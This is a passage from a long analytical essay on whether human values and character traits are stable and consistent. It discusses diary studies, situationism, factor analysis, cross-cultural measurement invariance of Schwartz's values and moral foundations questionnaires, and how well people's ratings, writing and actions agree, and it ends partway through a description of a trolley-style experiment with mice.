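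The formula also assumes that any two acts correlate equally, wherever they happen. Suppose instead that two acts at home correlate at 0.30, as do two acts at work, but a home act and a work act correlate at only 0.10. An average of 20 home acts then correlates at 0.90 with an average of 20 other home acts, but at only 0.30 with an average of 20 work acts. Putting ten of each into every average hides this difference, as with the mixed batches described earlier, because the averages then correlate at 0.85, slightly above the 0.83 in the simple case. Epstein himself warned that inappropriate averaging can lose information and may even make a measure less reliable.

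### Large swings around a steady average

William Fleeson had people carry small electronic diaries for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day, from 1 to 7, on five broad traits, including extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. A typical person's ratings covered much of the scale. But each person's average hardly changed from week to week, so people who were more conscientious than others one week usually were the next week too.

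Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, found something similar for feelings. They collected 3,512 reports from 42 people at random moments. Single responses were seldom very consistent across situations, but people's average levels tended to be consistent and stable. People who were consistent across one pair of situations also tended to be consistent across other pairs, so the unified view may describe some people better than others.

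A person's average behaviour can stay steady for more than one reason. Suppose Ruth is scrupulous about payroll but careless about returning things she borrows. If she does about 40 hours of payroll and borrows a couple of books every week, how scrupulous she is on average will barely change, because she keeps facing the same situations. A general trait would also keep her average steady. We could tell the two explanations apart if she retired. Her average should stay about the same if it reflects a general trait, but fall if it reflects two separate habits, because she would no longer be doing payroll.

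Fleeson's traits are also broader than values. In *A plague on both your houses*, the philosopher Alfano thinks diary studies of this kind suggest that most people behave predictably but have, at best, "low- or medium-fidelity traits". He cites other researchers who link agreeableness with compassion and conscientiousness with prudence. But someone can be agreeable because she is kind or because she is afraid of arguments, and a rating of her behaviour wouldn't show which.

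### If-then profiles

Mischel came to think that averaging discards some of the most useful evidence. With Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, he studied children at a summer treatment camp, where observers recorded how aggressive each child was in several kinds of situation, including being teased by another child, merely being approached by one, and being warned by an adult counsellor.

Suppose Tom lashes out when other children tease him but accepts warnings from adults, while Sam ignores teasing but shouts at any adult who warns him. If they are equally aggressive on average, a researcher who looked only at averages would think them alike. At the camp, patterns like these tended to recur in the same kinds of situation. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, call them behavioural signatures. On their theory, each person has a fairly stable network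 of beliefs, goals and feelings. Different situations activate different parts of it, so behaviour can change while the network stays the same.

The context-indexed view predicts such profiles better than either the unified view or the construction view. If each boy had a single level of aggression, one situation might provoke both boys more than the other, but Tom wouldn't be more aggressive than Sam in one and less aggressive in the other. If the boys constructed each reaction afresh from passing cues, their patterns would be unlikely to recur all summer.

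However, the several-latents view can also explain the profiles. Tom may want adults' approval everywhere, but this would restrain him only when an adult is likely to notice. His behaviour would then change with the situation while his values stayed the same. An observer could test this by watching how he responds to teasing when a counsellor is nearby. If he still lashes out, a general wish for approval is a poor explanation.

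Researchers also have difficulty deciding what counts as the same situation. Mischel distinguished the features an outsider would list, such as being in a bowling alley or an office, from the features that matter to the person. Someone criticised in both places may defend himself in the same way, although the places have little else in common. Defining situations by what matters to the person makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because researchers still have to group the situations in advance, perhaps from the person's own description.

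The psychologist John Johnson wrote in 1999 that the theory mostly gives new labels to the desires, beliefs and abilities that people already use to explain one another. That criticism doesn't affect the finding that the patterns recur. Alfano objects that Mischel and his colleagues developed the theory by studying troubled children, and he doubts that it can support a theory of adult virtue. His objection is a good reason to repeat the observations with adults, and to observe honesty or kindness as well as aggression.

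### Local traits and the defence of virtue

From the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used these experiments to argue against virtue ethics, the Aristotelian approach to morality that centres on good character. They defended a form of situationism, the thesis that situations explain conduct better than character traits do. Doris distinguished between two things people expect of a trait. They expect it to be stable, appearing repeatedly in similar situations, and consistent, appearing in very different situations too. An honest person in the usual sense would be honest at work, in love and at cards.

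Doris accepts that people often behave the same way in similar situations, but denies that most people behave consistently across different ones. He thinks they have local traits, which operate only in a narrow kind of situation. Someone might be honest about expense claims without being honest in general. Critics often accuse Doris and Harman of denying that traits exist, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006) points out that Doris has repeatedly said they do. In 2009 Harman wrote that he didn't think social psychology had shown that traits don't exist.

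Local traits fit Hartshorne and May's results well and are close to what the context-indexed view predicts. Narrower traits explain less, however. "Honest about expense claims" helps us predict Ruth's next decision about a claim, but "honest about mileage claims from men she likes" only describes what she has already done.

Many defenders of virtue ethics reply that virtue is rare, as Aristotle believed, which would explain why most people fail these tests. This reply protects the ideal but gives up the claim that an ordinary person's conduct expresses something general, which is the claim that matters for measuring values. Christian Miller takes a middle position. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks most people have mixed traits, neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. Such traits can operate in many kinds of situation, but someone with mixed compassion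 might help partly because she feels guilty about something else or is in a good mood.

Others reply that changing one's behaviour can be a sensible response to a changed situation. The late seminarians, for example, had promised to be somewhere. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, 65% of participants in one version obeyed orders to give what they thought were lethal electric shocks. But when two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, participants stopped there or one step later. The behaviour of the seminarians who never registered the man's distress is harder to explain this way, since they can't have weighed his needs against their promise. So is the effect of finding a dime, since finding one isn't a reason to help anyone.

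Alfano thinks both sides have argued badly. Critics of virtue relied on startling findings that trivial things, like a faint smell or a hidden hint of coldness, seemed to alter conduct, and many of these findings have failed to replicate. Instead of pointing this out, defenders often revised their theories until no experiment could count against them. Alfano prefers research on eight broad features of situations, such as whether there is a job to do, whether potential partners are present and whether deception is possible. By his figures, these account for 24% to 74% of the variation in behaviour, compared with 3% to 18% for broad traits. All eight can give a person reasons to act, so the results suggest that people respond strongly to what is at stake, not that they drift with whatever is around them.

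Rachana Kamtekar adds that consistency should be judged by a person's own values and plans. If Ruth thinks that small exaggerations by badly paid drivers are harmless but that managers ought to know better, she is applying the same standard when she excuses a driver's false claim and reports a manager's, even though she may seem erratic to a colleague. To check this, a researcher could ask her beforehand to sort invented claims into those she would report and those she would let pass, and then see whether she treats similar real claims the same way.

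## Value and moral questionnaires across cultures

Observing people for months is expensive, so most research on values relies on questionnaires. A respondent might read about someone who thinks protecting nature is important, then rate how similar she is to that person. Psychologists can learn little about her values from one answer or one act, so they collect many answers from many people and look for patterns. They use these patterns to infer how many values people have and whether people in different countries have the same ones.

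### From answers to factors

The usual method is factor analysis. Suppose a questionnaire asks about returning extra change, admitting to scraping a car and filing accurate expense claims. If people who agree strongly with one item tend to agree strongly with the others, a single unobserved quantity, called a factor, may explain why. The model treats each answer as a sum:

answer = baseline + loading × factor + remainder

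The baseline is the typical answer of someone with an average level of the factor. The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the factor, and the remainder is everything else, including mood and the wording of the question. On a standardised scale, the loading is the correlation between the item and the factor. An item with a loading of 0.6 therefore shares 0.6², or 36%, of its variance with the factor, and two such items have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

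The model assumes that the remainders are unrelated to each other. This is the mediation condition for a natural latent, because someone who knows the factor can learn nothing more about one answer from another. But the model doesn't assume redundancy. A single item with a loading of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variation in the factor unexplained. Three such items explain about 63% of it, and ten explain about 85%, by the same Spearman-Brown formula that applies to averages of acts. So a factor model can fit perfectly even if no single answer predicts the factor well, and only long batches of items come close to redundancy.

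Mediation is also hard to check with only a few items. Three items have three correlations between them, and the model has three loadings to adjust, so it can match almost any data. *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* had this problem with scales of three items each, which the basic model fits by definition. Four items have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit the data.

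### A circle of values

Schwartz's theory describes which values there are and how they relate to one another. He arranges them in a circle, like colours on a colour wheel. A person can often pursue neighbouring values, such as hedonism and stimulation, with the same act, while values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, tend to conflict. Researchers can divide the circle into as few as two broad values or as many as nineteen narrow ones, so the number of values is partly a choice about how much detail to include. This matters for the several-latents view because Schwartz's nineteen values need not be nineteen separate things.

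Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested the circle in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, using answers from 53,472 people in 32 languages. Each person read 57 short descriptions of other people, three for each of the nineteen values, and rated from 1 to 6 how similar the person described was to them. The questionnaire never uses the word "values". Schwartz and Cieciuch chose this indirect method partly because people may not have articulated values, which was also Fischhoff's concern.

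Schwartz and Cieciuch measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how strongly a scale would correlate with a second scale made of equally good items. For 15 of the 19 values, alpha was above 0.60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups. This is a fairly low standard, since three items reach it if they correlate at about 0.33. Achievement reached it in 27 groups, personal security in 16 and humility in only four. Alpha averaged 0.70 across all 19 values, so another three items about tradition, for example, would give similar but noticeably different scores. When the items were combined into four broad values, alpha averaged 0.84. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 9,590 people in China and also reported, in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025), that it measured the 19 values consistently.

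Schwartz and Cieciuch then drew a map on which two values lie close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. When they gave all 49 groups equal weight, the nineteen values appeared around the circle in exactly the order the theory predicts. They also mapped each group separately, and all 49 maps matched the overall map on the first dimension, which contrasts social with personal values. On the second dimension, which contrasts growth with self-protection, 40 groups matched, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly didn't.

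The correct order of the nineteen values is strong evidence that the answers have a common structure. Some of that structure may come from the wording, because people give similar answers to similar sentences. But wording is a weaker explanation for the tension between values on opposite sides of the circle, since a person can say without contradiction that both safety and excitement matter a great deal to her.

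### Comparing one country with another

Ruth and a payroll manager in Japan may have the same score for tradition without valuing it equally. To compare their scores, the questionnaire has to work the same way in both countries, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Measurement invariance has three levels, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Grade | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare | Result in 49 groups |
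|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which value | The general structure | Passed for three of the four broad sets of values, and for the fourth after adjustments |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly values relate to other things | Passed for three sets, and nearly for the fourth after adjustments |
| Scalar | The baselines as well | Group averages | Failed for all four sets |

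To see why baselines matter, suppose a description of someone who wants to be wealthy sounds greedier in one language than in another. People who read the greedier version might all rate themselves half a point lower, however much they want money. Their country's average would then make them seem to care less about wealth than their neighbours, even if they care just as much.

The failure at the scalar grade means the 49 groups can't be ranked by how much they value tradition, power or anything else on the list. It doesn't show whether the groups' values differ. The fit also fell by much more than Schwartz and Cieciuch allowed. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, they allowed a drop of 0.01 when they required equal baselines, but the fit fell by 0.07 to 0.12. They had expected this with so many groups, and they think smaller sets of similar countries may well pass.

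The model for the fourth set of values, which includes achievement and two kinds of power, needed adjustments because mediation failed. In 13 groups, answers about having ambitions and being successful were still related after accounting for how much people valued achievement. Schwartz and Cieciuch added direct links between such items, and the model then fitted in every group. The links are reasonable because the items mean nearly the same thing, but a researcher who adds a link wherever the model fails is no longer testing it.

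Similar problems affect the short questionnaire in the European Social Survey, which runs in many countries every two years. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) report in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* that the questionnaire's 21 items could separate only seven of the ten original values, and that these seven passed the metric grade but not the scalar one. One remedy is to require that baselines be nearly equal instead of exactly equal. This allows more comparisons, but researchers have to decide how large a difference they can ignore.

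Even within one country, the ranking of values depends somewhat on wording. In most of the 49 groups, people rated caring for those close to them near the top and dominating others near the bottom. People probably do value caring more, but they may also have rated dominance lower because "make people do what she wants" is an unflattering description of leadership.

### When the circle becomes a line

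Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, point out that the mapping method most researchers use is biased towards showing a circle. They ran a stricter test of the circle on 318 tables of correlations among Schwartz's ten original values. The tables came from 88 studies and the European Social Survey and covered 251,239 people. They sorted the tables into eight clusters with similar correlations and tested each cluster separately.

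Three clusters fitted well, both statistically and in the order of the values, but two, containing 79 of the 318 tables, clearly failed. In those two, the values formed two clumps instead of a circle, with self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power in one and the remaining five values in the other. One of the failed clusters was mostly Eastern European, but many Eastern European tables were in another cluster where the values were nearly in the right order, so region can't be the whole explanation.

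A different cluster had good statistical fit, but all ten values were on the same side of the circle. Even the values furthest apart had an estimated correlation of 0.62, so people who rated one value highly tended to rate its supposed opposite highly too. This could mean that some people care more than others about everything. A more mundane explanation is that some people choose high ratings whatever the question, which is called acquiescence. Most of the tables in that cluster came from an older questionnaire on which people rate abstract values directly. In a recent review of measures, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, the newer method of describing other people performed best among the questionnaires for Schwartz's values.

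Yes-saying can hide a real conflict between values. Suppose two opposed values would correlate at −0.3 if everyone used the rating scale in the same way. If yes-saying accounts for 12% of the variation in each score and is unrelated to the values themselves, the correlation becomes 0.12 + 0.88 × (−0.3), or about −0.14. If it accounts for 32%, the correlation becomes 0.32 + 0.68 × (−0.3), or about +0.12, and the conflict seems to disappear. Yes-saying can also create a factor where there is none, because it makes answers to unrelated questions rise and fall together.

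Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, analysed 98 national samples from the European Social Survey. They estimated that yes-saying accounted for between 12% (Belgium in 2006) and 32% (Turkey in 2008) of the variation in answers. The contrast between growth and self-protection accounted for 22% in Austria in 2002 but 2% in Turkey in 2008. This contrast was usually weakest in poorer countries, and Strack and Dobewall conclude that the circle of values in those countries becomes an ellipse or even a line.

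Researchers often deal with yes-saying by subtracting each person's average rating from all of their ratings. If some of a person's ratings are above their own average, others must be below it, so the subtraction makes unrelated answers look opposed. Strack and Dobewall warn that this could exaggerate the conflict between growth and protection. They cite Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz, who compared the average of five growth items with the average of seven protection items and found correlations between −0.7 and −0.4 within European samples. But if all 21 answers on the questionnaire were unrelated and equally variable, the subtraction alone would produce a correlation of about −0.40, so the weakest of those results is not evidence of a conflict.

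The subtraction can't explain the order of the values around the circle, because it affects all pairs of unrelated answers equally. It also doesn't explain why growth and protection are more opposed in richer countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch found the same link with development in their own data, and suggest that people in richer societies have more freedom to pursue personal growth. But the samples with the most yes-saying also had the weakest contrast between growth and protection, so people in poorer countries may simply use the rating scale differently. We can't tell from these surveys which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

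### Five moral foundations, or six

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, applies a similar approach to moral judgement. It holds that people everywhere are born prepared to develop several kinds of moral concern, which each culture shapes in its own way. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers measure them with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30-item and 20-item versions. One statement about purity, for example, is that chastity still matters for teenagers, even if many people now think it doesn't.

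Two teams tested the short version across many countries and reached different conclusions. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz studied 30 societies and found that the five factors held in both WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and others (*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, 2019). Iurino and Saucier studied 27 countries, and *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) cites their results as evidence that the five-factor model may not be valid across countries.

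Much of the disagreement comes from how the teams grouped people. Doğruyol and colleagues compared WEIRD with non-WEIRD samples, while Iurino and Saucier began with one country at a time. In each of the first nine countries they tried, at least one estimated correlation between foundations was above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation and usually means that the model has more factors than the data can support. Such estimates are also more likely in small samples, and most of these countries had only a few hundred participants. But a model can also fit a large mixture of countries without fitting each country separately.

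The teams also had different standards for success. Doğruyol and colleagues called the model stable because the same statements reflected the same foundations in both groups, although the loadings differed and the questionnaire therefore failed at the metric grade. Neither team's result justifies comparing average scores across cultures, so the two teams agree more on this practical question than their conclusions suggest.

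Some of the statements were also poorly chosen. The lecture slides *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory* cite the statement that the government must above all protect people from harm. Someone who cares deeply about harm may reject it because she distrusts governments. The slides also list comparisons that failed within a single country, such as those between Black and White Americans and between social classes in Sweden.

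Atari and colleagues addressed several of these problems with the MFQ-2, a new 36-item questionnaire developed with data from 25 populations. It splits fairness into equality (treating everyone the same) and proportionality (rewarding people in proportion to their contributions). Ruth might think that everyone in her office should get the same bonus, or that those who worked hardest should get more, and the old questionnaire counted both views as fairness.

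The new version fits much better. According to the slides, it passes at the scalar grade, which would allow researchers to compare averages. However, Atari and colleagues used the alignment method, which estimates group averages while tolerating some differences in loadings and baselines. This test is less demanding than the strict one that Schwartz's questionnaire failed.

Later studies mostly support the six foundations. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, reanalysed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana and found all six. They also tested whether two deeper factors lie behind the six, an "individualizing" one that protects each person and a "binding" one that holds groups together, but found only weak evidence for them. If that result holds elsewhere, a person's concern for loyalty and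 authority will predict her concern for purity less well than the theory suggests. But trainee teachers at one university may not represent Ghana as a whole.

Wild and colleagues also describe a British and American study that supported the six foundations but further split loyalty into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a nation. The number of factors seems to depend partly on how many questions researchers write about each subject, so it is a poor guide to how many separate values a person has.

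### What is true of people may not be true of a person

All of these correlations come from comparing people with one another. The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that such patterns need not hold within any one person, and Denny Borsboom and colleagues had made a similar argument about latent variables a year earlier. For example, people who exercise a lot tend to have slower resting pulses than people who don't, but anyone's pulse speeds up during exercise.

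Schwartz's theory describes conflicts within a person, but most of the evidence for its circle of values is about differences between people. This is a problem for the theory because a pattern found between people may not hold within each of them. People who rate excitement highly tend to rate safety lower, but someone might book adventurous holidays only when her savings are healthy, so feeling safe makes her want more excitement. Conversely, people in Turkey may hardly differ from one another in how they balance growth against protection, yet each of them may feel torn between the two.

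The same score can also have different causes, as with agreeableness. Ruth may be honest because she thinks lying is wrong, while a colleague is honest only because he is afraid of getting caught. A single honesty factor could describe how both differ from less honest people, even if their honesty has no psychological cause in common.

Part of this objection has a good answer. If Ruth's honesty never changes, her answers will vary from week to week only because of mood, attention and other passing influences. A factor analysis of her answers alone would find no honesty factor, although honesty is the reason they are all high. So the lack of a factor in one person's answers isn't evidence that the person lacks a stable value. Also, for some purposes, only the differences between people matter. An employer choosing between two applicants wants to know which is more honest, whatever the reason.

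But to know how Ruth herself would weigh honesty against loyalty, we need many comparisons from her. The task in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important values from a list provides these, and so gives a separate ranking for each person.

Most value questionnaires also ask about life in general. Schwartz's descriptions don't usually say whether the person is at home, at work or in a shop, so Ruth has to average over these places or answer for whichever comes to mind. Suppose she is very honest at home but less honest at work. She might give the same middling answer to every question about honesty, which would make her answers agree closely. This is the problem of mixed batches again, except that Ruth does the mixing herself. A clear honesty factor is therefore poor evidence against the context-indexed view. In a better test, researchers would write each item separately for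 home, work and other settings, and see whether the answers group by value or by setting.

### Networks without a hidden cause

Borsboom and others have developed an alternative to factor models called network models, which have no latent variable. Instead, the things the items measure affect one another directly. Caring about nature might lead Ruth to read about droughts, which might make her care more about poor farmers, and that might make her more worried about the climate. Her answers on all three subjects would then be related, though no single value caused them.

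It can be impossible to tell the two models apart from correlations alone. Three items that each have a loading of 0.6 all correlate with one another at 0.36. A network explains the same correlations with a direct link between each pair. The strength of each link is the correlation that remains between two items after a researcher allows for the third:

(0.36 − 0.36²) / (1 − 0.36²) ≈ 0.26

Both models fit these data perfectly. With more items, some factor models and some network models remain mathematically equivalent.

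Atari and colleagues used network analysis to find which of the six moral foundations were most closely connected to the rest, and the results differed between populations. So even if people everywhere have the same six concerns, the relations between them vary. This is some evidence against the idea that one arrangement of moral values underlies human judgement in every culture.

An experiment could better distinguish between the models. Suppose a film about fishing makes Ruth care more about the sea. If her concerns affect one another directly, the change should gradually spread to her views on farming and poverty. If they are all effects of one general value, the film should change those views only if it changed that value. A defender of the factor model can always say that it did, so the experimenters would have to choose a narrow message and predict beforehand which answers would change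 and in what order.

The theorem about natural latents applies in either case, because it is about information, not causes. Temperature is a natural latent even though it doesn't push the molecules in a gas, which push one another directly, like the concerns in a network. Similarly, if Ruth's concerns have made one another more consistent over the years, any large batch of her answers might reveal their overall direction, and two observers could agree about it. But someone who wanted to change her values would need to know whether they had one common cause or had formed by influencing one another.

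## Agreement between words, ratings and actions

If a person's values form one stable whole, their ratings, writing and conduct should all reflect the same values. The most direct test is to compare the three. Researchers usually do this across many people, checking, for example, whether those who rate nature as more important than others do also do more to protect it.

### How much agreement to expect

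Two imperfect measures of the same thing never agree perfectly. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much their errors lower a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between people. If an honesty questionnaire has a reliability of 0.70 and a single honest act has a reliability of 0.20, the two would correlate at only 0.37 (the square root of 0.70 × 0.20), even if both reflected exactly the same honesty.

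If a researcher observes a correlation of 0.20, she can divide it by 0.37 to estimate the correlation she would find with error-free measures, which is about 0.53. She can check the estimate by averaging 20 acts for each person. The reliability of the acts should rise to 0.83, and the observed correlation to 0.53 × √(0.70 × 0.83), or about 0.41.

The correction magnifies uncertainty too. With 370 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 has an uncertainty range of about 0.10 to 0.30, which the correction widens to 0.27 to 0.80. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If people who exaggerate their kindness on a questionnaire also exaggerate how often they helped a neighbour, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

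If the unified view is right, corrected correlations should be close to 1. A corrected correlation of 0.53 means that honest answers and honest acts share only 28% of their lasting variation. A defender of the view who attributes the gap to lasting obstacles, such as a low income, would have to measure those obstacles and show that agreement improves after adjusting for them.

### Ratings and everyday acts

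Most studies rely on people's reports of their own behaviour. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, chose common acts that should express each of Schwartz's ten original values. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching acts. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to theirs, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

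Norms may explain the weak result for benevolence. Nearly everyone keeps promises to friends, whether from kindness or because others expect it, so keeping a promise is weak evidence of how much someone values kindness.

Values and actions are more likely to agree when researchers choose acts because they seem to express a value. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) instead took 209 everyday acts from an existing inventory and asked 703 Polish adults how often they had done each one in the past year. About two weeks later, the same adults filled in Schwartz's questionnaire on nineteen values. Most correlations between acts and values were weak, and the table includes some of the strongest.

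| Act | Most positive correlation | Most negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Following a religious programme on radio or TV | Tradition, 0.37 | Hedonism, −0.25 |
| Buying a book | Freedom of thought, 0.32 | Hedonism and wealth, both −0.11 |
| Getting drunk | Hedonism, 0.26 | Obeying rules, −0.19 |
| Changing a habit to help the environment | Protecting nature, 0.25 | Freedom of action and public image, both −0.10 |
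| Giving money to charity | Tradition and a safe society, both 0.13 | Hedonism, −0.12 |

Getting drunk was related to two opposed values, as the several-latents view predicts for an act that depends on a trade-off. But Skimina and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from that person's ratings, which tends to make values look more opposed than they are.

Giving to charity was almost uncorrelated with caring about people close to oneself (−0.01) or about justice for everyone (0.05). Values may still have influenced donors. Lönnqvist and colleagues call an act value-ambivalent if different people do it for opposing reasons. One donor may give out of pity for strangers and another to impress his colleagues. Across many donors, these opposing influences can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

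For each value, Skimina and colleagues also combined the ten acts most closely related to it. These sets correlated with their values at 0.32 on average, ranging from 0.25 to 0.45. Combining acts should raise correlations, but some of this increase comes from choosing and testing the acts on the same people. If all 209 acts were unrelated to a value and to one another, the ten largest chance correlations in a sample of this size would average about 0.09, and those ten acts combined would still correlate with the value at about 0.28. Chance can't explain single correlations as high as the one for tradition, but the weaker sets need to be tested on new people.

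People may also share a value but connect it with different acts. *How Do Values Affect Behavior?* names interpretation as one of three principles linking values to behaviour, along with accessibility and control. When students listed situations in which family security mattered, ten in João Pessoa, a dangerous Brazilian city, mentioned protecting the home against intruders, compared with two in Cardiff. When the value was protecting the environment, Brazilians more often mentioned saving water, while the British more often mentioned changing how they travel. A study that measured concern for the environment only by how people travel would therefore underestimate it among the Brazilians.

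In a sample of Australian adults, *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (2024) found that the values people considered highly important correlated more strongly with their behaviour one and two years later than the values they considered less important. For tradition and universalism, the same pattern held for donations to charity. A single correlation for everyone may therefore understate how well people's ratings predict their behaviour on the matters they care about most.

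The link between values and behaviour is hard to express as one figure because few studies have examined the same act repeatedly. The meta-analysis described in Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?* instead covers attitudes, which are narrower than values because they concern particular things, such as recycling. It found that the links between values and attitudes depend on the context people live in. Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* pooled 88 studies and found that attitudes correlated with later behaviour at 0.38 on average. The correlation was stronger when people were certain of their attitude or had direct experience of what it concerned. Fischhoff expected people to have ready answers under similar conditions.

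### Values in the moment

Remembering a whole year is difficult, so Skimina and colleagues also asked 374 people, seven times a day for a week, about the last 15 minutes. Participants described what they had been doing and rated how important various values had been to them while doing it. The researchers call these momentary ratings "value states" and a person's general priorities "value traits".

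*Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States*, an earlier paper on this kind of data, covered 13,873 acts. People's momentary ratings reproduced Schwartz's circle only when they had chosen what they were doing. This is better evidence of conflict between values than the questionnaires provide, because it comes from moments when people were acting.

However, the values that mattered most to people in the moment differed substantially from those they ranked highest in general. The paper concludes that momentary importance depends more on the situation than on a person's general ranking. The context-indexed view predicts this, but a situation may shift everyone's ratings without changing how people compare with one another, as with the hurried seminarians. To test the unified view, researchers would have to compare people in the same kind of situation and check whether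 those people fall in the same order as they do on the questionnaire.

### What other people see

People's reports of their values and their behaviour can agree because the same person gave both. That person may want to seem consistent, or may infer their values from what they remember doing. Bardi and Schwartz therefore also asked people who knew the participants to rate the participants' behaviour. These ratings correlated less strongly with the participants' values than the participants' own reports of their behaviour did.

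Part of the original agreement was probably an artefact, but acquaintances make mistakes too. A friend may not know whether someone studies late before an exam. Friends also tend to share values, and may assume the other person behaves as they would. Reports by acquaintances are therefore a useful check on self-reports, but not a definitive record of behaviour.

Researchers can avoid both problems by observing choices directly. In an online study in Türkiye, 1,099 people completed the MFQ-2, the newer moral foundations questionnaire, and played two games involving money. They decided how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally, and how much of a sum to share with another person. Their scores for care correlated at only 0.08 and 0.07 with the amounts they gave in the two games.

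Unreliable measurement can't easily explain correlations this low. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.85 and a single game only 0.30, a common cause would still produce a correlation of about 0.50. But the choice of questions mattered, since a rival questionnaire, based on the theory that morality evolved to help people cooperate, correlated with the two amounts at 0.22 and 0.15. The stakes were also small, because the experimenters carried out the decisions of only two randomly chosen participants and their partners. The results are evidence against using care scores to predict generosity in such games, and weaker evidence against a link between caring and helping people one knows.

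### Values inferred from writing

A questionnaire makes people describe themselves in a psychologist's terms. In *Values in Words*, Ryan Boyd and colleagues (2015) asked 767 people to write freely about their values and about what they had been doing, and to complete a standard values questionnaire. They identified themes in the writing, such as faith and family, from words that tended to occur together. These themes overlapped only modestly with the questionnaire scores, but predicted the behaviour people described better than the scores did.

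Boyd and colleagues concluded that questionnaires give an inadequate picture of people's values. But their result could partly reflect a shared method, because people described both their values and their behavior in writing. Someone who mentions church when describing her values will probably use the same word when describing her Sunday. A stricter test would compare what she writes about her values with a record of her conduct that she didn't write.

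In 2020, Vladimir Ponizovskiy and colleagues took the opposite approach and started from Schwartz's theory. Their Personal Values Dictionary lists words associated with each of his ten values, and a computer counts how often they occur in a text. The counts were related to the writers' questionnaire scores, but generally too weakly for one to replace the other. Counting words also ignores how they are used, so it can't distinguish a sentence about despising money from one about wanting more of it.

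Language models can make that distinction. In 2025 Haoran Ye and colleagues described a method in which a model breaks a text into short statements and judges whether each supports or opposes a value. Such a model may agree well with human readers about what a text expresses, but that doesn't show whether the text expresses what its author cares about in general, because people write for particular audiences and occasions. Portman (2014) studied nearly 200 years of speeches by Finland's rulers and found that speeches on religious occasions emphasised spirituality, conformity and tradition, whoever was speaking. Value scores from Ruth's work emails would likewise partly reflect what payroll managers write as part of their job.

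### One factor for risk, with the gambles outside

Renato Frey and colleagues made one of the most thorough comparisons of different measures in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017). They studied willingness to take risks, which is narrower than a value but related to the values of stimulation and security. They gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults. Some asked people how willing they were to take risks, and others how often they did risky things, such as smoking. The rest were tasks with real money at stake. In one task, people inflated a virtual balloon, earning more with each pump but losing those earnings if it burst.

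People's answers about their willingness to take risks shared a general factor, which extended to how often they actually did risky things. Narrower factors covered particular kinds of risk. The general factor was highly stable in 109 people whom the researchers tested again six months later. But the money tasks correlated only weakly with the self-reports and contributed little to the factor. They also agreed poorly with one another, as Andreas Pedroni and colleagues reported from the same project in *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (2017).

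The tasks were less reliable than the questionnaires, so some disagreement was inevitable. If a task has a reliability of 0.40 and a questionnaire 0.80, their scores would correlate at only about 0.57 even if both measured the same trait. But correcting for unreliability would raise an observed correlation of 0.10 only to 0.18, which is still far too low for both to be measuring the same thing.

On the context-indexed view, this could be because people treat risk differently in a balloon task than in decisions about their health. On the construction view, it would be because the tasks are unfamiliar. Or the tasks may measure skills, such as arithmetic and learning from feedback, as much as any attitude to risk.

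Smoking is arguably better evidence of a general risk preference than a laboratory balloon game, but the activity records were also self-reports, so some of their agreement with the other answers may come from how people see themselves. Hospital or accident records would be a stronger check. For now, the general factor is good evidence that people describe their own risk-taking consistently, but weak evidence that they would show the same preference in any choice involving risk.

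### Real and imagined dilemmas

People's intentions are more closely related to their actions than their general values are, but even intentions predict actions imperfectly. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that changed what people intended to do. A medium-to-large change in intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) tested moral judgements in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Participants first answered a series of imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Later, each of 192 people stood in front of two cages, one holding a single mouse and the other five. They were told that a machine would shock the five mice unless they pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. No mouse would be harmed, but they did not know this.

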